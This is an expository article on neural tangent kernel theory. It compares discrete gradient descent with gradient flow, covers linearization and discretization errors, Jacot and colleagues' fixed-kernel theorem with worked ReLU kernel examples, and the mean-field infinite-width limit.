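# The neural tangent kernel and the error of treating gradient descent as a continuous flow

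## Background: networks, training steps and kernels

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function that measures how much a small training step on one input changes a neural network's output on another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), where they proved that it stops changing during training when the network's hidden layers become infinitely wide. In that limit, training a network reduces to kernel regression, a method that statisticians understood long before deep learning. The theorem describes continuous-time training of an infinitely wide network that behaves as if it were linear in its weights, whereas computers train finite networks in separate steps. Researchers have since studied how much error these two idealizations introduce. Following their arguments takes some calculus and a little linear algebra.

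### Networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a function $f(x; w)$ of two things: an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and a long list of adjustable numbers $w$, the weights. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, worked with about the simplest interesting case, a network with one hidden layer:

$$f(x; w) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\, \sigma(v_j \cdot x).$$

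Each of the $n$ neurons computes a weighted sum $v_j \cdot x$ of the input and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$. The network multiplies the results by output weights $a_j$ and adds them up. A common choice of $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. The number $n$ is the width, and the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ keeps a sum of many random terms at a moderate size. A deep network feeds the outputs of one layer of neurons into the next.

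Training needs $m$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a desired output $y_i$. The squared loss adds up the squared errors:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(f(x_i; w) - y_i\big)^2.$$

The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ lists the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent starts from random weights $w_0$ and repeatedly moves a short way in the opposite direction:

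$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\, \nabla L(w_k).$$

The factor $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, whereas NTK theory mostly concerns the full gradient.

### Curvature

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a simpler one. To first order, a small change $\Delta$ in the weights changes the loss by $\nabla L(w) \cdot \Delta$, as if the loss surface were a tilted plane. The second-order expansion adds the bending of the surface:

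$$L(w + \Delta) \approx L(w) + \nabla L(w) \cdot \Delta + \frac{1}{2}\, \Delta^\top H(w)\, \Delta.$$

Here $H(w)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector, positive where the surface bends up and negative where it bends down. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. If the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue anywhere, the loss is convex, and every local minimum is a global one.

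A quadratic with two weights, an example that Petersen and Zech (2024) work through in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, shows how curvature limits the step size $\eta$. Let $L(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}(12p^2 + q^2)$, which has curvature 12 in one direction and 1 in the other. A step of gradient descent multiplies $p$ by $1 - 12\eta$ and $q$ by $1 - \eta$. Both shrink towards the minimum at zero only if $\eta$ is below $2/12$; above that, $p$ overshoots by more each time and the iteration diverges. The best compromise is $\eta = 2/13$, which shrinks both weights by a factor of $11/13$ per step and leaves about 3.5% of the starting distance after twenty steps, with $p$ changing sign at every step. For any quadratic bowl, the limit is 2 divided by the sharpness.

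### Gradient flow and Euler's method

Divide the update rule by $\eta$ and let $\eta$ go to zero, counting time as $t = k\eta$. The steps merge into a smooth path, the gradient flow:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L(w(t)).$$

Gradient descent can also be derived from gradient flow. Euler's method approximates the solution of a differential equation by moving in a straight line at the current velocity for a time $\eta$, then recomputing the velocity. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021) point out in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* that Euler's method for gradient flow is exactly gradient descent. Numerical analysts have therefore long studied this kind of discretization error, the gap between gradient descent after $k$ steps and gradient flow at time $k\eta$. In machine learning, however, the steps are the actual process and the smooth path is the approximation, whereas an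 engineer simulating a planet's orbit uses steps to approximate a smooth path.

A Taylor expansion in time gives the size of the error. Over one step, the flow moves the weights by

$$-\eta\, \nabla L + \frac{\eta^2}{2} H\, \nabla L + \dots$$

and gradient descent keeps only the first term. That leaves an error of order $\eta^2$ per step, the figure that *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) also gives. The leading term contains the Hessian and the gradient, so the error is large where the surface is steep and sharply curved. Reaching a fixed time $t$ takes $t/\eta$ steps, and if the errors simply add up, the total is proportional to $\eta$. They need not simply add up. In directions of negative curvature, neighbouring paths of the flow move apart exponentially, and an early error grows with them.

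On the two-weight quadratic, gradient flow over a time of $2/13$ multiplies the gentle coordinate $q$ by 0.857, and a gradient descent step of that size multiplies it by 0.846. For the steep coordinate $p$, the two factors are 0.158 and −0.846. The flow moves $p$ most of the way to the minimum, while gradient descent overshoots and lands nearly as far away on the other side. Because the flow never overshoots, it has no counterpart to gradient descent's limit on the step size.

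Theorists use the flow because it is easier to analyse. By the chain rule, the loss along the flow satisfies $dL/dt = -\|\nabla L\|^2$, so it never increases. For gradient descent, the same claim holds only under a condition on $\eta$, and proving it requires bounding the second-order terms. *Neural Tangent Kernels* (Sutherland, 2024) describes the usual approach, which is to analyse the continuous limit and then check that gradient descent does not stray too far from it.

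### Kernels and kernel regression

A kernel is a function $K(x, x')$ that measures the similarity of two inputs. The usual way to build one is to choose a list of features $\phi(x)$ and take the inner product $K(x, x') = \phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')$. For a single number $x$, the features might be $(1, x, x^2)$, which gives $K(x, x') = 1 + xx' + x^2x'^2$.

Kernel regression fits the model $g(x; c) = c \cdot \phi(x)$ to data. The model can be a complicated curve in $x$, but it is linear in the coefficients $c$, and training adjusts only those; the features stay as they were. The squared loss is then a convex quadratic in $c$ with the same Hessian everywhere. Its solution has the form

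$$g(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_j\, K(x, x_j),$$

where the numbers $\alpha_j$ come from a system of $m$ linear equations whose matrix $G$ has the entries $G_{ij} = K(x_i, x_j)$. The features themselves have dropped out, so there may be infinitely many of them. When there are more features than examples, many choices of $c$ fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent from $c = 0$, with a small enough step size, picks out the one with the smallest norm.

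Kernel regression also has a training process that one can write down in full. Let $r$ be the vector of the $m$ errors on the training examples. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets the discrete and continuous versions beside each other:

$$r_{k+1} = (I - \eta G)\, r_k, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = -G\, r.$$

Each eigenvector of $G$ is a pattern of errors across the examples. If its eigenvalue is $\lambda$, each training step multiplies that pattern by $1 - \eta\lambda$, and in continuous time the pattern shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. The training error goes to zero if every eigenvalue is positive and the step size is within the limit above. If an eigenvalue is zero, training leaves the corresponding pattern of errors unchanged. The nonzero eigenvalues of $G$ are also those of the Hessian in $c$, so they determine both the speed of learning and the largest stable step size.

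### Two approximations with two errors

The standard derivation of the NTK gets from a neural network to these equations by two separate moves. One replaces the network with its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights around their starting values:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x; w) = f(x; w_0) + \nabla_w f(x; w_0) \cdot (w - w_0).$$

This linearized network is still nonlinear in $x$ but linear in $w$, so training it is a case of kernel regression. The features are the gradients $\nabla_w f(x; w_0)$, and their kernel is the NTK at the start of training. The linearization error is the difference between the original and linearized networks after the same training. The other approximation replaces gradient descent with gradient flow, which introduces the discretization error.

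An example with a single weight separates the two. Let the network be $f(w) = w^2$, with one training example whose target is 1.44, and let training start at $w = 1$. The linearization around that point is $2w - 1$. The table gives the outputs of the network and its linearization after a total training time of 0.1.

| Training | Network $w^2$ | Linearized network $2w - 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 0.1 | 1.1837 | 1.1760 |
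| Ten steps of 0.01 | 1.1569 | 1.1475 |
| Gradient flow | 1.1545 | 1.1451 |

In the first column, the discretization error falls from 0.0292 to 0.0024 as the steps get ten times smaller. The linearization error is 0.0094 in both of the last two rows, so smaller steps don't reduce it.

The linearization error shrinks when the weights stay closer to their starting values or the network is wider. For the one-hidden-layer network above, with a smooth $\sigma$ and fixed output weights, Sutherland bounds the error by a constant times $\|w - w_0\|^2 / \sqrt{n}$. The bound is useful only if the weights stay close to $w_0$ as the network widens, and much of the proof of the kernel theorems consists of showing that they do. Widening the network does not remove the discretization error, because even kernel regression, which is linear from the outset, has one.

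A proof can therefore use either approximation, linearizing the network or treating training as a continuous flow, without the other. Petersen and Zech show directly for discrete steps, without using gradient flow, that gradient descent drives the training loss to zero when a model is close enough to its linearization. Du and colleagues first analyze gradient flow on the actual nonlinear network, whose kernel changes slightly during training, and then redo the proof for steps of positive size.

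### What theorists wanted to explain around 2018

The problem that drew people to this subject came from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and replaced the training labels with random ones. An image-classification network with 1,649,402 weights, far more than the 50,000 training images, still learned every label. Its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network, trained without any explicit safeguard against overfitting, also reached 100% on the training images and classified 85.75% of new images correctly. The training procedure had not been tuned for random labels, yet fitting them took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, with about a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger network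 fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

It is no surprise that an overparameterized network, meaning one with more weights than training examples, can fit its training data perfectly. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2m + d$ weights can match any labels on $m$ examples with $d$ input numbers each. Du and colleagues stressed that it is harder to explain why gradient descent finds such a fit from a random start. The squared loss is convex in the network's outputs, but the outputs depend nonlinearly on the weights, and the loss is far from convex in the weights. In general, gradient descent could stall at a poor local minimum or a saddle point, but in practice it kept reaching zero loss.

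Some earlier researchers studied the shape of the loss surface and showed that, for wide enough networks, every local minimum at which the loss is differentiable has zero training error. But the ReLU makes the loss non-differentiable at some points, and nobody could show that gradient descent reaches a differentiable minimum. Others analyzed the training process itself but assumed Gaussian inputs and labels generated by a hidden network of the same kind, and real data satisfies neither assumption. In 2018, Jacot and colleagues still wrote that it was not known what the training of neural networks converges to.

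In October 2018 Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent takes a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network to zero training loss, provided no two inputs are parallel. In November *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) extended the result to deep networks. These proofs explain why training succeeds, at least for very wide networks, in much the same way. The weights hardly move from their random starting values, so the kernel matrix that governs the errors hardly changes. The proofs require widths far greater than any in use, and *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is an attempt to reduce them. The proofs also don't explain why a network that can memorize noise predicts well on real data, a question still under study in *Benign interpolation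 and Occam's razor* (2026).

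## The 2018 theorem: an infinitely wide network follows a fixed kernel

The convergence proofs of late 2018 depend on a matrix that governs how fast a network's training errors shrink. Jacot and colleagues had described this matrix earlier that year and worked out how it behaves as the network widens. It can be defined for a network of any width with a few lines of calculus.

### From weight updates to an equation for the errors

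Let the network have weights $w_1, \dots, w_P$, and let $r_i = f(x_i; w) - y_i$ be its error on training example $i$. For the squared loss, one step of gradient descent changes the weight $w_p$ by

$$w_{p,k+1} - w_{p,k} = -\eta \sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j\, \frac{\partial f(x_j)}{\partial w_p}.$$

Now divide by $\eta$ and let $\eta$ go to zero:

$$\frac{dw_p}{dt} = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j\, \frac{\partial f(x_j)}{\partial w_p}.$$

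This is the line at which the discrete update becomes a derivative, and it is the only approximation in the derivation. The chain rule then gives the rate at which the output on example $i$ changes:

$$\frac{df(x_i)}{dt} = \sum_{p} \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial w_p}\frac{dw_p}{dt} = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big[\sum_{p} \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial w_p}\frac{\partial f(x_j)}{\partial w_p}\Big]\, r_j.$$

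The bracket is the neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x_i, x_j)$, the inner product of two gradients. The targets are constants, so the errors change at the same rate as the outputs:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\Theta\, r.$$

An entry of $\Theta$ is large when the same weights influence the outputs on both inputs, so correcting the error on one input shifts the output on the other. The formula for $df/dt$ also holds for inputs outside the training set, so it describes how training changes the predictions on them.

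*Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Kalvankar, 2026) derives the kernel without taking the limit. A first-order Taylor expansion of the output around the current weights gives $r_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta\,\Theta_k)\, r_k$, where $\Theta_k$ is the kernel at step $k$. The dropped terms are of order $\eta^2$ and involve second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. They vanish for a model that is linear in its weights, which makes the discrete rule exact.

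The equation for $r$ looks like the one for kernel regression, except that $\Theta$ changes with the weights. Halverson's *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists why $\Theta$ looks hopeless to work with: it is a sum over every weight, and the strongest modern networks have trillions; it changes over time; and it is random because the starting weights are random. These difficulties disappear in an infinitely wide network with the right scaling.

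### The NTK parameterization

Jacot and colleagues write a network with $L$ layers of weights as

$$h^{(1)}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, W^{(1)} x + \beta b^{(1)}, \qquad h^{(l+1)}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_l}}\, W^{(l+1)} \sigma\big(h^{(l)}(x)\big) + \beta b^{(l+1)}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of input values, $n_l$ is the width of hidden layer $l$, and $h^{(L)}$ is the output. The vectors $b$ hold the biases, constants that each neuron adds to its weighted sum, and $\beta$ scales them. Every weight and bias starts as an independent draw from the standard normal distribution.

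Most software leaves out the factor $1/\sqrt{n_l}$ and draws the weights with variance $1/n_l$. The two versions can represent the same functions, but their gradients differ. Without the factor, the derivative of the output with respect to one output weight does not shrink as the network widens. The kernel adds up $n_l$ squares of such derivatives, so it grows in proportion to the width, and any fixed step size eventually becomes too large. The factor makes each square $n_l$ times smaller, which turns the sum into an average. It also weakens the effect of the weights relative to the biases, and Jacot and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 to compensate. They trained with a step size of 1.0, which they compare to a step size of 0.01 in an ordinary network of width 100.

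The fixed kernel depends on this choice of scaling. Dividing the output by $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$, with a matching step size, leads to the mean-field limit, in which the kernel changes during training.

### The kernel before training

A wide network's output is a sum of many independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian. As the width goes to infinity, the outputs on any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian with mean zero. A random function with jointly Gaussian values is called a Gaussian process, and because this one has mean zero, its covariance function describes it completely. Radford Neal proved this for networks with one hidden layer in the 1990s. According to Halverson, the result drew little interest for years, until researchers extended it in the 2010s to deep, convolutional and attention-based networks.

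The covariance can be computed one layer at a time. Let $\Sigma^{(l)}(x, x')$ be the covariance between the values that a neuron in layer $l$ takes, before the nonlinearity, on two inputs. Then

$$\Sigma^{(1)}(x,x') = \frac{x \cdot x'}{d} + \beta^2, \qquad \Sigma^{(l+1)}(x,x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u)\,\sigma(u')\big] + \beta^2,$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are Gaussian variables whose variances and covariance come from $\Sigma^{(l)}$.

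For the tangent kernel, the simplest case is the one-hidden-layer network from the background section, which has no biases and no scaling of the input. Differentiating with respect to the output weights $a_j$ and the hidden weights $v_j$ gives

$$\Theta(x,x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big[\sigma(v_j \cdot x)\,\sigma(v_j \cdot x') + a_j^2\, \sigma'(v_j \cdot x)\,\sigma'(v_j \cdot x')\; x \cdot x'\Big].$$

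This is an average of $n$ independent random quantities with the same distribution, so by the law of large numbers it converges to its expected value, which depends on the distribution of the starting weights and not on the particular draw.

The first theorem of Jacot and colleagues extends this to any depth. At initialization, as the hidden layers widen, the kernel converges to a deterministic limit that satisfies

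$$\Theta^{(1)} = \Sigma^{(1)}, \qquad \Theta^{(l+1)} = \Sigma^{(l+1)} + \dot\Sigma^{(l+1)}\, \Theta^{(l)},$$

with every function evaluated at the same pair of inputs and $\dot\Sigma^{(l+1)} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u)\,\sigma'(u')]$. The term $\Sigma^{(l+1)}$ comes from training the newest layer. The product comes from training all the layers below it, whose influence reaches the output through the slopes of the nonlinearity. The proof is by induction: a network with one more layer is a smaller network followed by the nonlinearity and a random linear map, and the law of large numbers applies to the neurons in between. The theorem requires only that $\sigma$ be Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, so it covers the ReLU.

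The recursion also shows what happens in very deep networks. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that for most variances of the starting weights and biases, the kernel approaches a constant exponentially fast as depth grows. This constant is the same for every pair of distinct inputs, so the limiting kernel is useless for prediction. The kernel approaches its limit much more slowly at a special set of variances called the edge of chaos. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the fixed-kernel version of a 300-layer network did no better than guessing from any starting variances, while stochastic gradient descent on the actual network learned the task from an edge-of-chaos start. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that the infinitely wide model still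 makes sensible predictions if its depth and training time grow at suitable rates with the size of the dataset.

### The kernel of a two-layer ReLU network

For the ReLU, the expected values in the recursion have simple formulas. Cho and Saul published them in 2009, and *Neighborhood Sampling Does Not Learn the Same Graph Neural Network* (2025) restates them for every layer of a deep network. Take the one-hidden-layer network above, with standard normal weights, both layers trained, and inputs of length 1. If the angle between two inputs is $\delta$, in radians, then

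$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)\sigma(u')] = \frac{\sin\delta + (\pi - \delta)\cos\delta}{2\pi}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u)\sigma'(u')] = \frac{\pi - \delta}{2\pi}.$$

The second formula is the probability that a randomly chosen neuron is active on both inputs. Multiplying it by $x \cdot x' = \cos\delta$ and adding the first gives the kernel, which Kalvankar also derives:

$$\Theta(\delta) = \frac{\sin\delta + 2(\pi - \delta)\cos\delta}{2\pi}.$$

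| Angle between inputs | From output weights | From hidden weights | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 60° | 0.304 | 0.167 | 0.471 |
| 90° | 0.159 | 0 | 0.159 |
| 120° | 0.054 | −0.083 | −0.029 |

Training the network to raise its output on one input therefore raises its output about half as much on an input 60 degrees away and lowers it very slightly on one 120 degrees away.

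### Why the kernel stays fixed during training

The second theorem of Jacot and colleagues shows that, as the hidden layers widen, the kernel at every training time up to a fixed horizon $T$ converges to the same limit as at initialization. In this limit, the matrix in $dr/dt = -\Theta r$ is constant, and training the network is kernel regression.

A wide network can learn even though its kernel and its individual weights hardly change, because the effects of many small weight changes add up. In the two-layer network, the derivative of the output with respect to any single weight is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so in a fixed time each weight moves a distance of that order. With 10,000 neurons, a weight that starts at around 1 moves by something like 0.01. The effect of this movement on the output is the distance times the derivative, which is of order $1/n$. Gradient descent moves the weights of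 all $n$ neurons in directions that reduce the error, so together they change the output by a finite amount.

The kernel is also an average over neurons, but here the small changes do not add up to a large one. Each term shifts by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the average shifts by no more than that order. The proof by Jacot and colleagues gives this rate.

A more general version of the argument uses the second derivatives of the network's output. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) restates a result for networks with smooth nonlinearities and a linear last layer. Within any fixed distance of the starting weights, the gradient of the output stays bounded, and the size of the matrix of second derivatives is at most of order $(\log n)^c/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ depends only on the architecture. The total distance the weights travel also stays bounded as the network widens,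 even though the number of weights grows. So the gradient and the kernel barely change during training. For the same reason, the linearization error vanishes as the network widens.

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, calculated that a Taylor argument cannot give the expected linearization error, which shrinks like one over the square root of the network's size, if it tracks only the largest change in any single weight. The argument does give that error if it uses the Euclidean length of the whole change in the weights.

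Whether the hidden layers learn features in this limit depends partly on the definition of feature learning. Jacot and colleagues already noted that the change in each neuron's activation vanishes while the collective effect does not. St-Arnaud and colleagues measured this in wide ReLU networks. The changes in single activations shrank with width, but the norm of all the changes in the last hidden layer did not, and they take this as a reason not to describe the kernel regime as free of feature learning. If feature learning means that the kernel changes, however, there is none in this limit, because the kernel depends on an average over neurons and a finite total change spread over infinitely many of them leaves that average unchanged.

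### The conditions of the theorem

Unlike the proof that the kernel converges at initialization, the proof that it stays constant during training requires the nonlinearity to be twice differentiable with a bounded second derivative, which rules out the ReLU. A ReLU neuron's slope jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in its weights can switch it on or off for a given input. Jacot and colleagues considered the condition a convenience for the proof and used ReLUs in their own experiments. A few months later, Du and colleagues gave a proof that covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

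The theorem also requires that the norm of the training signal, integrated over the training time, stay bounded as the network widens. The training signal is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. For the squared loss, it is the vector of errors, which shrinks during training, so the condition holds. The signal can also come from another source, such as the second network in a generative adversarial network, where two networks train against each other.

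The theorem's most artificial condition is that the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one at a time, starting with the first, so each layer receives inputs that are already exactly Gaussian. Real networks tend to have layers of similar width. Jacot and colleagues expected the result to hold when all the widths grow together, but their theorem does not cover that case, and it gives no width at which the approximation becomes good. The convergence proofs of late 2018 gave explicit widths, though enormous ones.

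The theory now has a version that a computer has checked. Zhu formalized the argument for two-layer networks in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies each step of a proof. The theorem covers a smooth, bounded nonlinearity, with the hyperbolic tangent as the worked case, and it keeps the biases fixed. The output weights start as pairs of +1 and −1. Under explicit conditions on the width, and with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, the gradient flow exists, is unique and satisfies

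$$\|r(t)\|^2 \le \|y\|^2\, e^{-\lambda_0 t/2},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix on the data. The only assumption about the data is that $\lambda_0$ is positive. This is a statement about gradient flow, so it leaves the discretization error untouched.

### Solving the squared-loss case

With a constant kernel, the equation for the errors has the solution $r(t) = e^{-\Theta t}\, r(0)$. As in kernel regression, the error pattern that belongs to an eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. For a new input $x$, the prediction at time $t$ is

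$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\Theta t}\big)\big(y - f_0(X)\big),$$

where $X$ stands for the training inputs and $\Theta(x, X)$ is the row of kernel values between $x$ and each of them. Hayou and colleagues give the same formula with $t$ divided by the number of examples, because they average the loss over the examples instead of summing it.

Take two training inputs at 90 degrees in the ReLU example. The kernel matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.159 off it. Its eigenvectors are $(1, 1)$, the errors that the two examples have in common, with eigenvalue 1.159, and $(1, -1)$, the difference between them, with eigenvalue 0.841. Suppose that the outputs start at zero and the targets are 1 and 0. The errors start at $(-1, 0)$, which is half of each pattern, so

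$$r(t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-1.159\,t}\,(1, 1) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-0.841\,t}\,(1, -1).$$

At time 1 the outputs are 0.627 and 0.059. The output on the second input started at its target, but training on the first input has moved it away. It peaks at about this time and then falls, and by time 5 the outputs are 0.991 and 0.006.

If the two inputs are 60 degrees apart, the eigenvalues are 1.471 and 0.529. The common pattern now shrinks faster, but the difference takes 8.7 units of time to fall to 1% of its starting size, compared with 5.5 at 90 degrees. As the inputs move closer together, the smaller eigenvalue approaches zero, which fits the intuition that similar inputs with different labels are hard to learn.

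Training reaches zero error for any labels only if every eigenvalue is positive. Jacot and colleagues proved that they all are for distinct inputs of length 1 if the network has at least one hidden layer and its nonlinearity is Lipschitz and not a polynomial. Their proof relies on the biases. Kalvankar computed the eigenvalues for a ReLU network with inputs spread evenly over a circle, where the patterns are sine and cosine waves in the angle. With trainable biases, the eigenvalue is 0.351 for one oscillation around the circle, 0.079 for two and 0.0011 for ten. Without biases, it is exactly zero for every odd number of oscillations from three up. A ReLU equals half its argument plus half the argument's absolute value, so without biases the only odd functions that the kernel can produce are linear ones.

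These numbers are also an argument for early stopping, which means ending training before the error reaches zero. On the circle, after 10 units of time, the network has learned 97% of the slowest wave and about 1% of the one with ten oscillations. If the labels consist of a smooth signal plus noise that jumps around from point to point, stopping at that point keeps most of the signal and leaves out most of the noise. But if the signal itself oscillates quickly, early stopping leaves it out along with the noise.

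Jacot and colleagues examined the same effect on 512 MNIST digits. The kernel's largest eigenvalue was 0.0457, and the next two were 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue is nearly constant across the images, so a network in this regime corrects its average output about forty times faster than it learns anything that distinguishes one digit from another.

They then tested the theory on networks of finite width. They chose the targets so that the starting error consisted only of the second pattern, for which the limit predicts that the network's function moves in a straight line towards the target. They tried widths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the wider networks stayed closer to the line. Unexpectedly, the narrower ones converged faster. A separate experiment with four-layer networks suggests why. Even on a toy problem with inputs on a circle, the kernel had grown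 noticeably after 200 steps at width 500, though hardly at all at width 10,000, and a larger kernel has the same effect as a larger step size. Width had less effect on the final predictions. Networks with 50 and with 1,000 neurons per layer, fitted to four points on the circle, both ended up with nearly the distribution that the theory predicts.

### The trained network and the Bayesian posterior

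An untrained wide network is a draw from a Gaussian process. One can therefore also make predictions without gradient descent, by treating that process as a prior probability distribution over functions and conditioning it on the training data. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, note that this Bayesian calculation has an exact formula for a Gaussian process. The average prediction is $\Sigma(x, X)\,\Sigma^{-1} y$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the untrained network's output.

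Training gives a different answer. As time goes to infinity, the formula for $f_t(x)$ becomes

$$f_\infty(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1} y \;+\; \Big(f_0(x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1} f_0(X)\Big).$$

The bracketed term is the remaining effect of the random initialization. It is zero on the training inputs, and elsewhere it averages to zero over many initializations. So the average prediction has the same form as the Bayesian one, with the tangent kernel $\Theta$ in place of the covariance $\Sigma$.

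Suppose the ReLU example has one training input with target $y$ and a test input 60 degrees away. The Bayesian average prediction is $0.609\,y$ with a variance of 0.315, and trained networks predict $0.471\,y$ on average with a variance of 0.324. Jacot and colleagues point out that the average of the trained networks is also a Bayesian estimate, for a prior with covariance $\Theta$. But that prior would give a variance of 0.778, so it does not describe the spread of the trained networks, because they start as draws from a process with covariance $\Sigma$ and then learn through the kernel $\Theta$. If only the output weights were trained, the tangent kernel would equal $\Sigma$, and each trained network would be an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior.

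## The mean-field limit: an infinite network whose neurons move (2018 onward)

The factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the NTK parameterization keeps each neuron almost where it started. In April and May 2018, weeks before Jacot and colleagues released their theorem, four groups published a different infinite-width limit for networks with one hidden layer. In this limit, the output is scaled by $1/n$, every neuron moves a finite distance, and the kernel changes during training. The name "mean-field" comes from physics, where it describes systems in which each of many particles responds only to the average effect of the others.

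### A network as an average over neurons

Dividing by $n$ turns the one-hidden-layer network into an average:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \psi(x;\theta_j), \qquad \psi(x;\theta) = a\,\sigma(v\cdot x).$$

Here $\theta_j = (a_j, v_j)$ collects the $D$ weights of neuron $j$. For an image of 784 pixels, $D$ is 785, with one incoming weight per pixel and one outgoing weight. The output is an average over the neurons, so it doesn't depend on their order, only on how they are distributed over the $D$-dimensional space of possible weights. If $\rho$ is that distribution, the output is $f(x;\rho) = \int \psi(x;\theta)\,\rho(d\theta)$, which is also defined for infinitely many neurons.

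The derivative of the output with respect to one weight is now of order $1/n$. With a fixed step size, each weight would move by about $1/n$ per step and the output would hardly change. The step size therefore has to grow with the width, as $\eta = n\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ does not depend on $n$ and each step advances the training time by $\varepsilon$. The two scalings compare as follows.

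| Order of magnitude | Factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Factor $1/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the output with respect to one weight | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/n$ |
| Step size $\eta$ | fixed | proportional to $n$ |
| Movement of each weight in a fixed time | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | finite |
| Change in the output | finite | finite |
| Change in the kernel | at most $1/\sqrt{n}$ | finite |

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study training that uses each example only once. The relevant loss is then the expected squared error over the whole data distribution. Up to a constant and a factor of one half, it equals

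$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} V(\theta_j) + \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j} U(\theta_i,\theta_j),$$

with $V(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}[y\,\psi(x;\theta)]$ and $U(\theta,\theta') = \mathbb{E}[\psi(x;\theta)\,\psi(x;\theta')]$. A physicist would read this as the energy of $n$ interacting particles. The term $V$ is low where a neuron's output correlates with the target, and $U$ is high for two neurons with similar outputs, which discourages them from doing the same job. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, build their whole analysis on this picture.

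### The equation for the distribution

Differentiating the energy and multiplying by $n\varepsilon$ shows that one step of gradient descent moves neuron $j$ by $-\varepsilon\,\nabla\Psi(\theta_j;\rho)$, where

$$\Psi(\theta;\rho) = V(\theta) + \int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta') = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x;\rho) - y)\,\psi(x;\theta)\big].$$

The last expression is the correlation between the network's current error and the neuron's own output. Other neurons affect neuron $j$ only through the output of the whole network. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, every neuron follows $d\theta/dt = -\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)$, and the distribution satisfies

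$$\frac{\partial \rho_t}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot\big(\rho_t\,\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\big).$$

This is a continuity equation like those used for fluids, so the number of neurons in a small region changes only because neurons flow in or out. It is nonlinear because the velocity field depends on the distribution it moves. The network's width does not appear in it.

The equation for the errors from the kernel regime keeps its form. If the target is a function of the input and $r_t(x)$ is the error on input $x$, then

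$$\frac{d r_t(x)}{dt} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\Theta_t(x,x')\,r_t(x')\big], \qquad \Theta_t(x,x') = \int \nabla_\theta\psi(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\psi(x';\theta)\;\rho_t(d\theta).$$

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden derive this, with a kernel that now changes because $\rho_t$ does.

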